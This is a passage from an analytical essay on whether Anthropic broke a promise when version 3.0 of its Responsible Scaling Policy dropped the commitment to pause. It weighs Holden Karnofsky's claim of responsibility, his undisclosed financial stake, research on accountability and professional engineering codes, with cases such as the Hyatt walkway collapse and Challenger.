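Hubinger is right about the literal meaning of his words. But someone who asks when a company would actually pause presumably wants to know what it will do, and he gave no hint that the policy's text might not determine what the company does.

Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thinks Habryka chose a bad example but expects that this kind of thing did happen. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Thomas says that much of version 1.0 and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments look far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He thinks this showed "pretty poor judgement and merits criticism", and he counts himself among those who acted poorly. This is probably the best evidence on the question, because Thomas supports version 3.0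 and had little to gain by conceding it.

### What a right to revise changes

Anthropic always reserved the right to amend its policy. On Thomas's reading, the company promises to follow whatever its current published policy requires, and people should criticize it loudly if it doesn't. On this reading, a commitment lasts only until Anthropic changes the text, so version 3.0 broke no commitments.

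Habryka answered, "That's not how commitments work." A promise that the speaker can cancel at will gives no assurance in the cases where people most want it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued similarly that the point of a commitment is that others can rely on it when circumstances are unfavorable. In Scanlon's theory, only the person who received the promise can release the person who made it.

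A promise can have an exception and still rule a lot out, as METR's original proposal did. It let a developer continue if the developer judged the risk from its rivals unacceptable and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and governments that it was using the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe. METR added that the developer should be "accountable for the decision to proceed".

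Anthropic didn't use an exception of this kind in February 2026. Karnofsky doesn't think the catastrophic risk from current models is high, and the company dropped its commitment before the upper thresholds forced it to choose whether to keep it. If the policy had only created an expectation, the timing counts in Anthropic's favor, because people got a warning. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for that and thinks it showed more integrity than silently breaking the commitment later. If the policy was a promise, however, a warning wasn't enough, and it is hard to see who could have released the company from it, since nobody can consent on behalf of the public. The consultation with governments in version 1.0 was at best a partial substitute for that consent.

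What people were owed depends largely on what kind of revision they had reason to expect. A commenter called aysja argued under Karnofsky's post that people expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, but not to remove the rule that danger would trigger a pause. Karnofsky disagrees. He had worked on other projects that changed almost beyond recognition, and he says he would never have agreed that these policies would "only change in the details".

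He may well be right about what he would have said in 2023. But most readers had only the text, and version 1.0 set a much higher bar for loosening. The footnoted exception in the 2.x versions gave careful readers some warning. Mowshowitz points out that the exception read as if it were meant for emergencies, whereas version 3.0 lets Anthropic reach a dangerous threshold before anyone else. Anthropic seems to have made a real promise with some room for revision, and to have exceeded that room with version 3.0.

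### Who relied on it

Ó hÉigeartaigh asked Anthropic's staff when the company had decided that its commitments depended on a favorable environment. He accused Anthropic and its employees of using the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. He also thought it plausible, though he couldn't confirm it, that the commitments had helped to attract investors.

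Thomas accepts part of this. He says the policy "definitely played some role" in recruitment, though he thinks talk of not pushing the frontier mattered more, and he regrets whatever part he had in it. He says the aim on regulation was to show that such commitments worked so that lawmakers could adopt them. He wouldn't discuss fundraising, except to say that one early round came well before the policy.

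A principle of Scanlon's, as Lee (2010) quotes it in *Scanlon's Principle M*, forbids getting people to do something by leading them to expect a return one doesn't intend to give, when they foreseeably stand to lose a lot. Anthropic would have violated this in recruiting if it had attracted staff with the prospect of a pause it never meant to carry out. There is no good public evidence that it did this in 2023. Mowshowitz reports that Hubinger predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would at some point force a pause, so at least one prominent defender seems to have been sincere. Carelessness fits the evidence better than deceit, and Thomas more or less admits to carelessness.

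The charge is harder to dismiss for 2025. Thomas says that staff had wide access to early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January of that year, and that drafts close to the final text were even more widely visible for at least three months before release. Outsiders were still reading Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which opened with the same public commitment as before. Someone who joined Anthropic that autumn because of its promise to pause would have a strong complaint, since their future colleagues could see that the promise was in doubt. According to Mowshowitz, the board approved the change only "very recently", so Anthropic had no final decision to announce, but it could have told people that the commitment was under review.

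Karnofsky questions how much people relied on the old policy. He guesses that there is some truth in the complaints, but he is surprised by how few "tangible specifics" he has seen about who promised what and who made important plans based on those promises. He can't recall encountering such a case himself, though he had been at Anthropic for only about a year.

His doubt is reasonable, because the people who have spoken up most clearly mostly did not rely on the policy. Habryka spent years telling others that the security goals were unachievable. Ruben Bloom says employees gave him first the frontier promise and then the scaling policy as reasons to worry less, but he had predicted that competition would erode such commitments.

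Habryka describes others who relied on Anthropic's security commitment. He says that some leaders in effective altruism and some AI safety researchers argued that it was important to beat China to powerful AI. When he objected that China would steal the model, they replied that Anthropic had committed to preventing that. He thinks this led to bad strategic decisions. Another commenter, who had discussed this level of security with funders and policy researchers about a year earlier, had never heard anyone mention Anthropic's policy. A reader who commented under Mowshowitz's post had believed in the pause commitments and now takes nothing from the company at face value, but doesn't mention any decision that depended on that belief.

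The lack of specifics matters a lot for compensation but much less for whether Anthropic broke a promise, since the man with the secret changed no plans either. It is also a little unfair to expect outsiders to supply the details when Anthropic recruited these employees and could ask them.

### What Karnofsky inherited

Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made the commitment, so he isn't to blame for its wording, but that doesn't cancel what the company owed. Companies couldn't make useful promises if each new manager could disown the old ones. Someone who takes over a policy should count its promises as reasons against changing it, even if they would never have made those promises themselves. They should also describe the promises accurately and press the company to warn people early of any change.

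Karnofsky's record on accuracy is fairly good. Habryka, who is scathing about other employees, says that Karnofsky's statements to him have been clear and consistent. Another commenter disagreed, citing Karnofsky's report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which describes companies delaying development "if needed" until safeguards are ready. The report also suggests an escape clause for when a rival who ignores such commitments is close to building more capable models. Karnofsky was evidently thinking about conditional commitments well before he joined Anthropic.

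He did less well at giving early warning. When Anthropic issued version 2.2 in May 2025, he was already pushing to replace the policy. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he was frustrated to see people treat the original as a "sacred cow". If he already knew in May that people did this, he knew that readers would take the opening sentence more seriously than he did. He may have had no say over that sentence, and an adviser can't announce a change that the board hasn't approved. But Anthropic repeated the assurance while he was advising it, so he can't attribute it to his predecessors.

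He had a further duty because he helped design the idea. He knew METR had meant developers to announce openly when they used the exception, and to accept accountability for going ahead. He was unusually well placed to notice if Anthropic's staff left the exception out when describing the policy.

### Whether blame discourages people from admitting mistakes

1a3orn, a commenter on X, noticed that opponents of the change tended to talk about broken promises and duties, while its defenders talked about the greater good. Habryka replied that both sides were right. Like Mowshowitz, he thinks Anthropic can be right to drop its commitments and still be accountable for breaking them.

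It is a familiar position in ethics that someone can do the right thing and still owe compensation to a person harmed by it. In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1978), the philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who gets caught in a blizzard, breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker does the right thing but still owes the owner for the furniture.

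Anthropic is less innocent than the hiker because it wrote the commitment it later had to abandon. Habryka thinks the old policy was so obviously unworkable that Anthropic should never have published it. If he is right, the main fault was making the promise in 2023 and repeating it afterwards. Karnofsky's claim about the 2026 change doesn't cover those earlier decisions.

Karnofsky thinks this sort of blame makes people "afraid of making mistakes, afraid of admitting mistakes" and reluctant to change things that aren't working. He wants critics to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. The incentives he describes are real. The reader who had lost trust in Anthropic was also distressed that people were punishing it more for breaking safety promises than they punished OpenAI for, in the reader's view, laughing at the idea of safety. A company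 that sees this might well promise very little.

A modest promise would be an improvement for a company that can't keep an ambitious one. The bigger problem with his view is that safety policies, including the new Roadmap, work by making it embarrassing to fall short. That pressure mostly disappears if a company can lower a standard it is about to miss without anyone holding it against the company. As Mowshowitz writes, people getting angry was the enforcement mechanism. Karnofsky accepts that there should be "some friction" in revising the policy, though less than there was this time, and some presumption against loosening seems to be that kind of friction.

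Critics can take his worry seriously by being careful about what they blame people for. Anthropic deserves criticism for giving careless assurances and correcting them late, and some credit for admitting that the old policy wasn't working. The reaction to Thomas suggests people can make this distinction. He conceded more than anyone else at the company, and Mowshowitz said his answer was about as good as one could have hoped for, given the facts.

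### What repair could consist of

Anthropic could begin by admitting, as Thomas did, that it gave people a stronger assurance than it was prepared to keep, and that some of them joined or supported the company partly because of that assurance.

It could also be clearer about the word "commitment". Thomas says no version of the policy explains exactly what the word means. He has suggested describing the new undertakings as "committed to under this policy", but Mowshowitz and Habryka want Anthropic to say only that it is "intending" to do these things. Changing the verb would help less than stating who can change each undertaking, on what grounds and with how much notice. If a new version only has to be published by the day it takes effect, people could get no notice at all. A few months' notice would give them time to object or change their plans.

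Anthropic could invite current and former employees who relied on the old policy to come forward, then respond to each of them and help anyone who wants to leave. Whether any of them has a legal claim is a separate question.

Anthropic may still be able to promise something close to the original. One commenter, I. M. J. McInnis, asked Amodei to say publicly that a pause is possible and desirable, and aysja noted that Anthropic had signed no statement that it would pause if everyone else did. A company that objects only to pausing alone could sign such a statement without giving up much. Karnofsky could also publish his private document on when he thinks a unilateral pause would be right, as Habryka has asked him to do. He says he may turn it into a public piece. Publishing it would let people see what he thinks they can still expect, without committing the company to anything.

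Anthropic can also regain some trust by doing what it now says it will do. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two of its Roadmap goals, by launching ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. It also clarified two passages of the policy that readers had found unclear. These steps are small compared with a promise to stop. The delay of at least six weeks in training its latest model, in November 2026, counts for more because it presumably cost the company something and the new policy's narrow pause conditions may not have required it. Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, but it is unclear whether six weeks is long enough to count.

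## Weigh what the author stands to lose and to gain

Mowshowitz risked a little of his reputation by promising to admit it if he was wrong. Karnofsky risked some of his by putting his name to version 3.0. How much readers can conclude from that depends on what he could lose and whether a careless author would have had more to lose.

### When a claim is cheap

The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but they can learn something from a degree if able people find it easier to get one. If a degree took everyone the same effort, able and less able applicants would have equal reason to get one, and employers would learn nothing from it. In the same way, a claim of responsibility is informative only if someone careless or insincere would stand to lose more by making it.

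Suppose an author gains $1 million by publicly taking responsibility for a policy change, perhaps because the change meets less resistance with a respected name behind it. If the author turns out to be wrong, the damage to their reputation is equivalent to losing $10 million. A careful author has a 5 percent chance of being wrong and an expected loss of $500,000, while a careless author has a 30 percent chance and an expected loss of $3 million. Only the careful author comes out ahead by taking responsibility, so doing so gives readers some evidence that the author was careful.

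This stops working if failures are hard to trace to the change, or if the gain is large enough.

| Invented case | Gain from the claim | Careful author's expected loss | Careless author's expected loss | Who makes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People trace every failure to the change | $1 million | $500,000 | $3 million | Only the careful author |
| People trace one failure in ten | $1 million | $50,000 | $300,000 | Both |
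| People trace every failure, but the gain is larger | $5 million | $500,000 | $3 million | Both |

In the last two cases, an author stands to lose little by making the claim. With a gain of $1 million, readers can use the claim to tell the two authors apart only if people trace more than a third of failures.

The gain here is only what the author gets from speaking up. Any money from the policy change itself arrives whether or not somebody takes responsibility for it, but it gives the author a motive to believe that the change is good. An author who has talked themselves into a bad policy will put their own chance of error at 5 percent and make the claim as readily as a careful author would. High stakes therefore discourage bluffing much more than they prevent sincere mistakes.

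Immediate criticism doesn't distinguish the two authors either. Karnofsky got plenty of it, but a careless author would have got about as much. He was willing to put up with some unpleasantness, which is to his credit, but that is little evidence of how well he had thought the policy through.

### Who would remember

The people most likely to hold Karnofsky to his claim are the AI safety researchers and forum regulars who argued with him under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. They remember old statements, as the argument over Hubinger's 2023 comment showed. Habryka and Hubinger had set up a prediction market connected with the old commitments. One commenter conceded that Habryka's perspective on such policies had "aged better than mine" and planned to write about why. So people in this community gain and lose standing over predictions they made two or three years earlier.

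Karnofsky has worked among these people for years and presumably cares what they think. But some of them may have reasons to go easy on him. While discussing who could review Anthropic's Risk Reports, he points out that many Anthropic employees are socially close to the AI safety community and could become major donors to its nonprofits. Someone who hopes for a grant from Anthropic's staff may not want to keep reminding one of them of a mistake for years.

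It is also unclear what would count as a mistake. If no catastrophe happens, that would be weak evidence for version 3.0, because a policy can considerably raise a small risk without a catastrophe following. If another company's model causes a catastrophe, critics would have to show that the company loosened its safeguards because Anthropic did in order to blame version 3.0.

Even harm from one of Anthropic's own models would be hard to trace to the policy change, because critics would have to show that the old policy would have stopped the company from building or releasing that model. Karnofsky doesn't believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. If he is right, he can't have caused much harm by removing the old text. During the long "grey zone" he expects, nobody could show whether he was right to drop the pause.

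There is also a limit to what one person can lose. No damage to Karnofsky's reputation would match the harm of a catastrophe that killed thousands of people.

His reputation is more at risk on smaller questions, because within a year or two readers can judge whether the Risk Reports are frank and whether other companies have started to publish their own, as he hopes. Judging by the invented example, readers should take these parts of his claim most seriously, because he could plausibly turn out to be wrong about them in public.

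### The money

Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. Anthropic didn't announce that it had hired him. Fortune (2025) reported it in February, after he updated his LinkedIn profile and a spokesperson confirmed the hire.

The size of the couple's stake became public on October 26, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) filed to sell shares on the Nasdaq exchange, without yet setting a price. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that the filing's ownership table credits Daniela Amodei with 241,408,940 shares as of September 30. About 264,500 of these, roughly a tenth of one percent, are stock options and restricted stock units held by her husband, Karnofsky, who may have others that vest later. Lichtenberg values the whole holding at $14.2 billion, using the price investors paid in the last private funding round,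 which is only a rough guide to what the shares would fetch. The filing's section on related-person transactions is the place to look for what Anthropic pays Karnofsky, because US rules require companies to describe large payments to directors' spouses there.

In an earlier online exchange, he disclosed that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. He also thought that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of that equity, if it had any effect, though he didn't expect this to reassure everyone.

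Version 3.0 looks like an exception. Karnofsky writes that declaring a model to have crossed one of the old policy's upper thresholds could have been "extremely damaging to the company". Removing that danger presumably makes the shares worth more. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's core business plan as having AI improve itself, and the company as saying it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. If so, a pause at the threshold for speeding up AI research would have hurt the part of the business that matters most to shareholders.

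The couple also have a financial reason to want safe models, because their shares would lose value if an Anthropic model caused a disaster. That incentive is weaker than it sounds, because a pause costs money at once, whereas a disaster may never come, or may come after the owners have sold. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) allows existing holders to sell shares in the offering, and Lichtenberg notes that all seven founders are listed as sellers, with the amounts still blank.

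The founders have promised to give most of their wealth away. One commenter under Karnofsky's post wondered whether this gives Dario Amodei an altruistic reason to soften the company's positions before a public offering, since the donations could greatly increase spending on AI safety. The commenter added that anyone who held equity and reasoned this way should worry about bias. That seems right, because someone who plans to do a lot of good with the money may find it easier to excuse a decision that brings in more of it.

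### What he disclosed, and to whom

Karnofsky makes clear that he works for Anthropic, but neither his post nor its five footnotes mention his marriage or his equity. Another commenter found it "truly astonishing" that people had written so much about the change without raising the "obvious financial conflicts of interest", and pointed out that Karnofsky stood to become a billionaire by marriage.

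Many of the forum's regulars already knew. The podcast summary in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* had described his "big financial stake" and concluded that nobody could see him as independent, wherever he worked. But a post that defends a company's most controversial policy change will reach people who don't follow the podcast. A sentence about his marriage would have helped those readers without hurting him with the ones who knew. The omission looks more like an oversight than concealment, but it is still a fault in a post about taking responsibility.

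He is stricter about the outsiders who review Risk Reports than about himself. He wants them to have "not just 'no equity in Anthropic'" but no connections that could even look like a conflict. A reviewer has to be more independent than an employee who is openly defending his own work, so the stricter standard isn't hypocritical. But it shows that he thinks financial and social ties can distort judgments about risk, or at least damage trust in them.

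Disclosure wouldn't have solved the problem anyway. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose that, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Estimating the value of coins is very different from setting AI policy, but the result is a reason to want a decision-maker without the conflict, as well as disclosure of it.

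The Anthropic filing describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a body of "financially disinterested trustees", but the board only had to consult the Trust about version 3.0 of the safety policy. The filing also lists Daniela Amodei as chairperson of the board. Her husband had spent a year developing the policy, and Anthropic hasn't published whether she took part in the board's decision on it. If she stepped aside, it would help for Anthropic to say so.

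### What an interest does to an argument

A financial interest doesn't refute an argument. Karnofsky says that a company in the grey zone would look alarmist if it paused, and readers can assess that claim without knowing about his marriage. Anyone who dismisses it because of his shares hasn't checked whether it is true. Habryka, who has no such stake, also thinks the old policy was unworkable.

The interest matters more where readers have to take his word for something, such as the pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments. His account of that pressure is fairly credible because it is unflattering to the company. His assurance that the company made no unreasonable calls deserves less weight, because a shareholder would want people to believe it.

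What he stands to lose or gain also matters when he weighs risk reduction against business goals. He wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", and says this is because he thinks balancing the two reduces risk more, not because he intrinsically values business goals. Even so, someone has to judge how much pain is too much. Part of that pain would fall on his own family, and it would be surprising if this never affected his judgment.

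His consistency is only a partial defense. He was writing about exceptions to such commitments in 2023, long before he joined Anthropic, so he probably didn't invent the argument to suit his employer. But his wife had co-founded the company in 2021, so he already had an interest in it when he started thinking about these policies.

### What happens to people whom regulators name

There is good evidence that people can lose a great deal when somebody with power identifies them as responsible. *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) followed all 2,206 people whom US authorities identified as responsible in 788 enforcement cases over misleading financial statements between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93 percent had lost their jobs, most of them explicitly fired by the company. About 28 percent faced criminal charges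 and penalties, with prison sentences averaging 4.3 years. Managers were more likely to lose their jobs if the misconduct had cost shareholders more and if the company was better governed.

The study covers only people whom the authorities caught and named, so the chance that a dishonest manager gets fired might be far lower than 93 percent. The authorities could also check the managers' statements against accounting rules and use falling share prices to show the damage. Nobody has an equivalent for version 3.0. Karnofsky announced what he was doing, whereas these managers had misled investors, so their punishment is a poor guide to what he faces.

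The importance of an outside body that can investigate and impose penalties does carry over. Karnofsky named himself, and no such body followed up. He is also unlikely to lose his job over the change, since Anthropic's leadership approved it and the company's president is his wife.

### How accountability changes judgment

Psychological evidence offers less support than the argument so far might suggest for heavier penalties on people in his position when things go wrong. Lerner and Tetlock's *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) reviews the experiments. In a typical one, researchers tell only some participants that they will have to justify their judgments to someone, then compare how well the two groups think.

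Accountability helped only under fairly specific conditions. People thought more self-critically if they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know. The audience also had to care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how people reached the decision than in how it turned out. People who knew what the audience wanted tended to shift toward it, and those who had already committed themselves tended to look for more reasons why they had been right.

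In one experiment in the review (Simonson and Staw, 1992), students chose which of two beers should get extra marketing money, learned that their choice had sold badly, and then divided a further budget between the two. Students who expected others to judge their decision process put less money into the failing beer than students who expected others to judge the result.

Lerner and Tetlock didn't calculate an average effect, so their review is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size. Most participants in the studies they reviewed were students doing short, artificial tasks. Karnofsky worked on a real policy for a year among colleagues who knew the subject, so the effects could be weaker or stronger in his case.

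If they do carry over, his claim of responsibility probably did little to improve version 3.0, because he had already favored the change for a year and could guess what many of his critics would say. The claim may even make it harder for him to change his mind. He remarks in a reply under the post that people regularly feel pressure not to admit they were wrong, and taking responsibility in public gives him more reason to feel that pressure.

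This complicates the lesson of the invented example. A larger penalty for failure makes a claim of responsibility more informative, but it may also make the person who faces it more defensive. Asking how a decision was made avoids some of this difficulty. Readers can ask Karnofsky which alternatives he rejected, what evidence would have changed his mind, and who inside Anthropic disagreed with him. He has answered the first question at length, and he and his critics can judge the answers without waiting for a catastrophe.

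## Test the conduct against professional codes of ethics

Engineers and programmers have long written down standards for judging one another's conduct without waiting for a disaster. Four codes of ethics bear on a change to a safety policy. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large membership society for computing professionals, addresses its current code to anyone who uses computing "in an impactful way" (ACM, 2018). IEEE, an international engineering society, has a shorter code. In 1999, ACM and IEEE's Computer Society jointly issued the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* for people who build software, including their managers and policy makers (ACM/IEEE-CS, 1999). The fourth code comes from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents a profession that US states license.

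Karnofsky came to AI from philanthropy and may not belong to any of these societies. The codes are still a useful test, because they record what people who build dangerous things expect of one another. His lack of a vote on version 3.0 wouldn't exempt him either, because ACM expects more of leaders and counts anyone with influence in an organization as a leader, with or without a title.

| Code | Public safety | Statements about risk | Interests | Unaddressed dangers |
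|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | Treat the public good as the primary consideration | Fully disclose limitations and potential problems | Be forthright about real or perceived conflicts | Report them; whistleblowing may be necessary |
| IEEE | Hold public safety paramount | Be honest and realistic | Avoid conflicts where possible; disclose the rest | Disclose them promptly |
| ACM/IEEE-CS | Approve only software believed safe on good grounds | Avoid deception, especially in public | Disclose unavoidable conflicts to everyone concerned | Tell appropriate people or authorities |
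| NSPE | Hold public safety paramount | Include all relevant information | Disclose known and potential conflicts | Notify the employer and any appropriate authority |

### Public safety

Karnofsky thinks version 3.0 reduces the risk from AI, so by his own account he put public safety first. The codes don't establish whether he is right, but some of their clauses are more specific. The ACM/IEEE-CS software code allows engineers to approve software only if they have "a well-founded belief that it is safe". A strict reader of that code would object that version 3.0 would often let Anthropic release its models during the "grey zone" Karnofsky expects, even though the company might lack such a belief throughout that period.

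ACM's newer code is easier to satisfy. It requires developers who can't reliably predict a system's risks to reassess them often or not deploy the system. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports roughly meet this requirement.

None of the four codes makes an exception for competition. An engineer who thinks a bridge is unsafe can't justify approving it by saying that another firm would build a worse one, yet Anthropic's official reason for version 3.0 was similar. The cases do differ, because refusing to approve a bridge protects the people who would have crossed it, while a company that stops developing AI may protect nobody if a rival's model can cause the same catastrophe. But almost every engineer under pressure has a competitor, so a code that allowed this excuse would rarely stop anyone. Someone who relies on it should at least have to show, each time, that holding back would achieve nothing.

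### Honesty and commitments

ACM's code includes the rule that "commitments should be honored" but gives no guidance on when a professional may revise one. Taken literally, this rule prohibits version 3.0. ACM also forbids members to misrepresent their organization's policies, which counts against any employee who told outsiders that Anthropic could not back out of the old policy.

Under another ACM clause, professionals who think a rule is unethical should consider challenging it through existing channels before breaking it, and must accept responsibility if they break it. This favors Karnofsky, who spent a year trying to change a policy he thought was doing harm and put his name to the result. Quietly ignoring the policy would have been much worse.

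The software code's requirement to set "proper and achievable goals" supports his case for replacing the old security targets, but it also counts against his decision to promote them in 2023. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he already thought companies couldn't protect model weights from states if transformative AI arrived very soon. He backed the goal anyway, partly because timelines were uncertain.

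ACM's advice on retiring old software may be the best guide to how Anthropic should have withdrawn its old policy. People can come to depend on a policy, as they can on software. ACM advises leaders to investigate the alternatives thoroughly, warn users long before support ends and help them move to something else. Karnofsky did consider alternatives, but outsiders got no official warning.

ACM/IEEE-CS also tell managers to attract engineers only with a "full and accurate description of the conditions of employment". Anthropic fell short of this in autumn 2025 if it told recruits about the commitment to pause without mentioning that staff were drafting its replacement.

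### Disclosure of interests

Karnofsky does worst on disclosure, which all four codes require. Under the NSPE code, which is the most specific, engineers who make a technical argument that an interested party has inspired or paid for must first identify that party and reveal any interest of their own. Karnofsky's post discloses his employer but not his marriage or his equity, so it falls short of this rule even though Anthropic knew about both.

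IEEE members also agree to avoid conflicts of interest whenever possible and to disclose the ones that remain. Karnofsky could hardly avoid having an interest, but Anthropic could have asked someone with no family tie to its president to lead the work. That person would probably have held equity too, so this would have reduced the conflict without removing it.

Karnofsky does better on NSPE's less obvious request that engineers name, whenever possible, the people individually responsible for designs and writings. The purpose is to give credit, but critics also learn whom to question. Karnofsky named himself, though Anthropic's version log contains no names.

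### Duties when overruled

Karnofsky got his way, so the duties of people who are overruled on safety would fall on any colleague who thought version 3.0 was dangerous. NSPE requires engineers to notify their employer and "such other authority as may be appropriate" if someone overrules their judgment in a way that endangers life. If the employer insists on plans that don't meet engineering standards, the engineer must also withdraw from the project. ACM, which is more cautious, accepts that whistleblowing may be necessary when leaders don't act, but warns that misguided reports can themselves do harm.

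A dissenting employee at Anthropic would find these duties hard to apply. Engineers have accepted standards for how strong a beam must be, but there is no equivalent for safety policies. The employee would also owe the company confidentiality. ACM makes an exception for evidence that someone has violated the law, the organization's rules or the code itself, but allows disclosure only to appropriate authorities. Anthropic's board had the power to change the company's rules, so the employee couldn't easily point to a violation of them. The employee could cite ACM's clause about honoring commitments, but it isn't clear which authority would act on it.

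### Why the codes bind AI staff weakly

Nobody needs a license or membership in a professional society to work on safety policy at an AI company. IEEE members agree to its code of ethics when they join, so a researcher who never joins hasn't agreed to follow it.

ACM can discipline only its own members, and its heaviest penalty is expulsion, after which a researcher could still keep their job. If a case goes to a hearing before the full council, three-quarters of the council must vote for any penalty. People normally have 180 days to complain, and for version 3.0 that period ended on August 23, 2026. ACM may decline a complaint for reasons such as another organization having a more substantial interest in the matter, and it keeps proceedings as confidential as it reasonably can.

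ACM rarely disciplines or expels members for breaking its code of ethics. In Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), Don Gotterbarn, who chaired the group that wrote the current code, recalled that ACM had done so under the previous code, but that it "didn't happen a lot". He said the society now prefers to talk to people about their decisions and help them repair any harm.

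### What a seal meant in Kansas City

A licensed engineer has more to lose. On July 17, 1981, two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, fell into the crowded lobby and killed 114 people. Jack Gillum was the engineer of record, the licensed engineer responsible for a building's structural design. His firm's drawings showed the second- and fourth-floor walkways hanging from the same long steel rods. The steel fabricator proposed two sets of shorter rods instead, so that the lower walkway would hang from the upper one. This doubled the load on the fourth-floor connections.

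Gillum had put his seal on the structural drawings, and his firm stamped the fabricator's revised drawings as reviewed. Nobody at the firm had calculated whether the connections would hold. Investigators at the National Bureau of Standards later found that even the original design would have supported only about 60 percent of the load the city's building code required.

Gillum and his project engineer, Daniel Duncan, argued that engineers customarily left the design of such connections to the fabricator. A state administrative judge rejected this argument in 1985 and found them grossly negligent. Missouri's licensing board then revoked their licenses, and an appeals court upheld the board's decision in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988). Under Missouri law, Gillum had accepted responsibility for the drawings by sealing them, even if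 someone else had done the detailed work. The American Society of Civil Engineers, which people join voluntarily, suspended him for three years.

Gillum eventually accepted that, as engineer of record, he was responsible. He spoke about the collapse at engineering conferences and said that any first-year engineering student could have found the flaw if someone had checked. By then, his acceptance changed little about what others could ask of him, because his seal had made him responsible before the hotel opened. Karnofsky, by contrast, chose whether to claim responsibility for version 3.0 and how to word the claim.

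NSPE lets an engineer sign and seal a whole project only if qualified engineers have signed each technical part. Version 3.0 covers biological weapons, computer security and the behavior of AI systems, and few people could competently answer for all of that alone. Karnofsky consulted the relevant teams, but outsiders don't know which specialists, if any, would sign each part.

### What refusing to sign achieved at Thiokol

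A required signature also gives someone the chance to withhold it. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers left the call to confer. Jerald Mason, a senior executive, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and the company recommended launching.

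Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign. Joe Kilminster, a vice president in Utah, signed instead. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died.

McDonald's refusal didn't stop the launch, because someone else at Thiokol was able and willing to sign. It mattered more afterwards, when a NASA manager gave the presidential commission an incomplete account of the discussion. McDonald spoke up and told the commissioners that Thiokol's engineers had opposed the launch, and his record made him hard to dismiss. Thiokol demoted him, but under pressure from Congress it reversed the demotion and put him in charge of redesigning the booster joints. He tells the story in *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009), written with the historian James Hansen.

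Refusing to sign can be worthwhile even if it fails, because it leaves evidence of who objected and when. If anyone at Anthropic refused to support version 3.0, the public has no evidence of it.

### Does reading a code change anyone's decisions?

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), by Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill, reports an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants read 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work and said what they would do. The researchers found that explicitly telling some participants to consider the ACM code had no effect on their answers, compared with those of a control group.

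With 168 participants, the study could have missed a small effect. The participants were also answering a survey, with no manager pressing them and nothing to lose. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes AI companies could improve their decisions by circulating a code of ethics.

Defenders of codes can reply that codes were never supposed to work by being read. The philosopher Michael Davis made a version of this argument in *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991), which discusses Lund's decision about *Challenger*. Davis treats a code as an agreement among engineers. An engineer who refuses unsafe work alone may lose the job to someone more compliant. If employers know that other engineers would refuse too, each of them can refuse with less risk. Penalties help by making it safer for each engineer to count on the others.

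The experiment didn't test this, because its participants answered individually and had no reason to think anyone else would follow the code. Gotterbarn seems to have meant something similar when he told Xconomy that ACM wanted its code to become part of the industry's "ethical ambience".

Davis's argument would be a good answer for a profession whose members broadly agree on their duties, but AI safety staff don't yet. The dispute over version 3.0 was partly about whether a company may cancel a commitment by amending the document that contains it, and employees who all cared about safety gave different answers. A shared rule on that point would probably help more than asking everyone to read the ACM code.

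### Licensing AI safety staff

A license would add the missing penalty, but software engineers have shown little interest in one. ACM opposed licensing them in 1999 because it considered the field too immature for a license to give the public much assurance. US licensing boards introduced a professional engineering exam in software in 2013 but dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

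More recent efforts have focused on AI auditors. AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, would create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. ISACA, a professional association for auditors of computer systems, launched a voluntary certificate in AI auditing the same year. Neither would cover an employee who drafts a company's safety policy.

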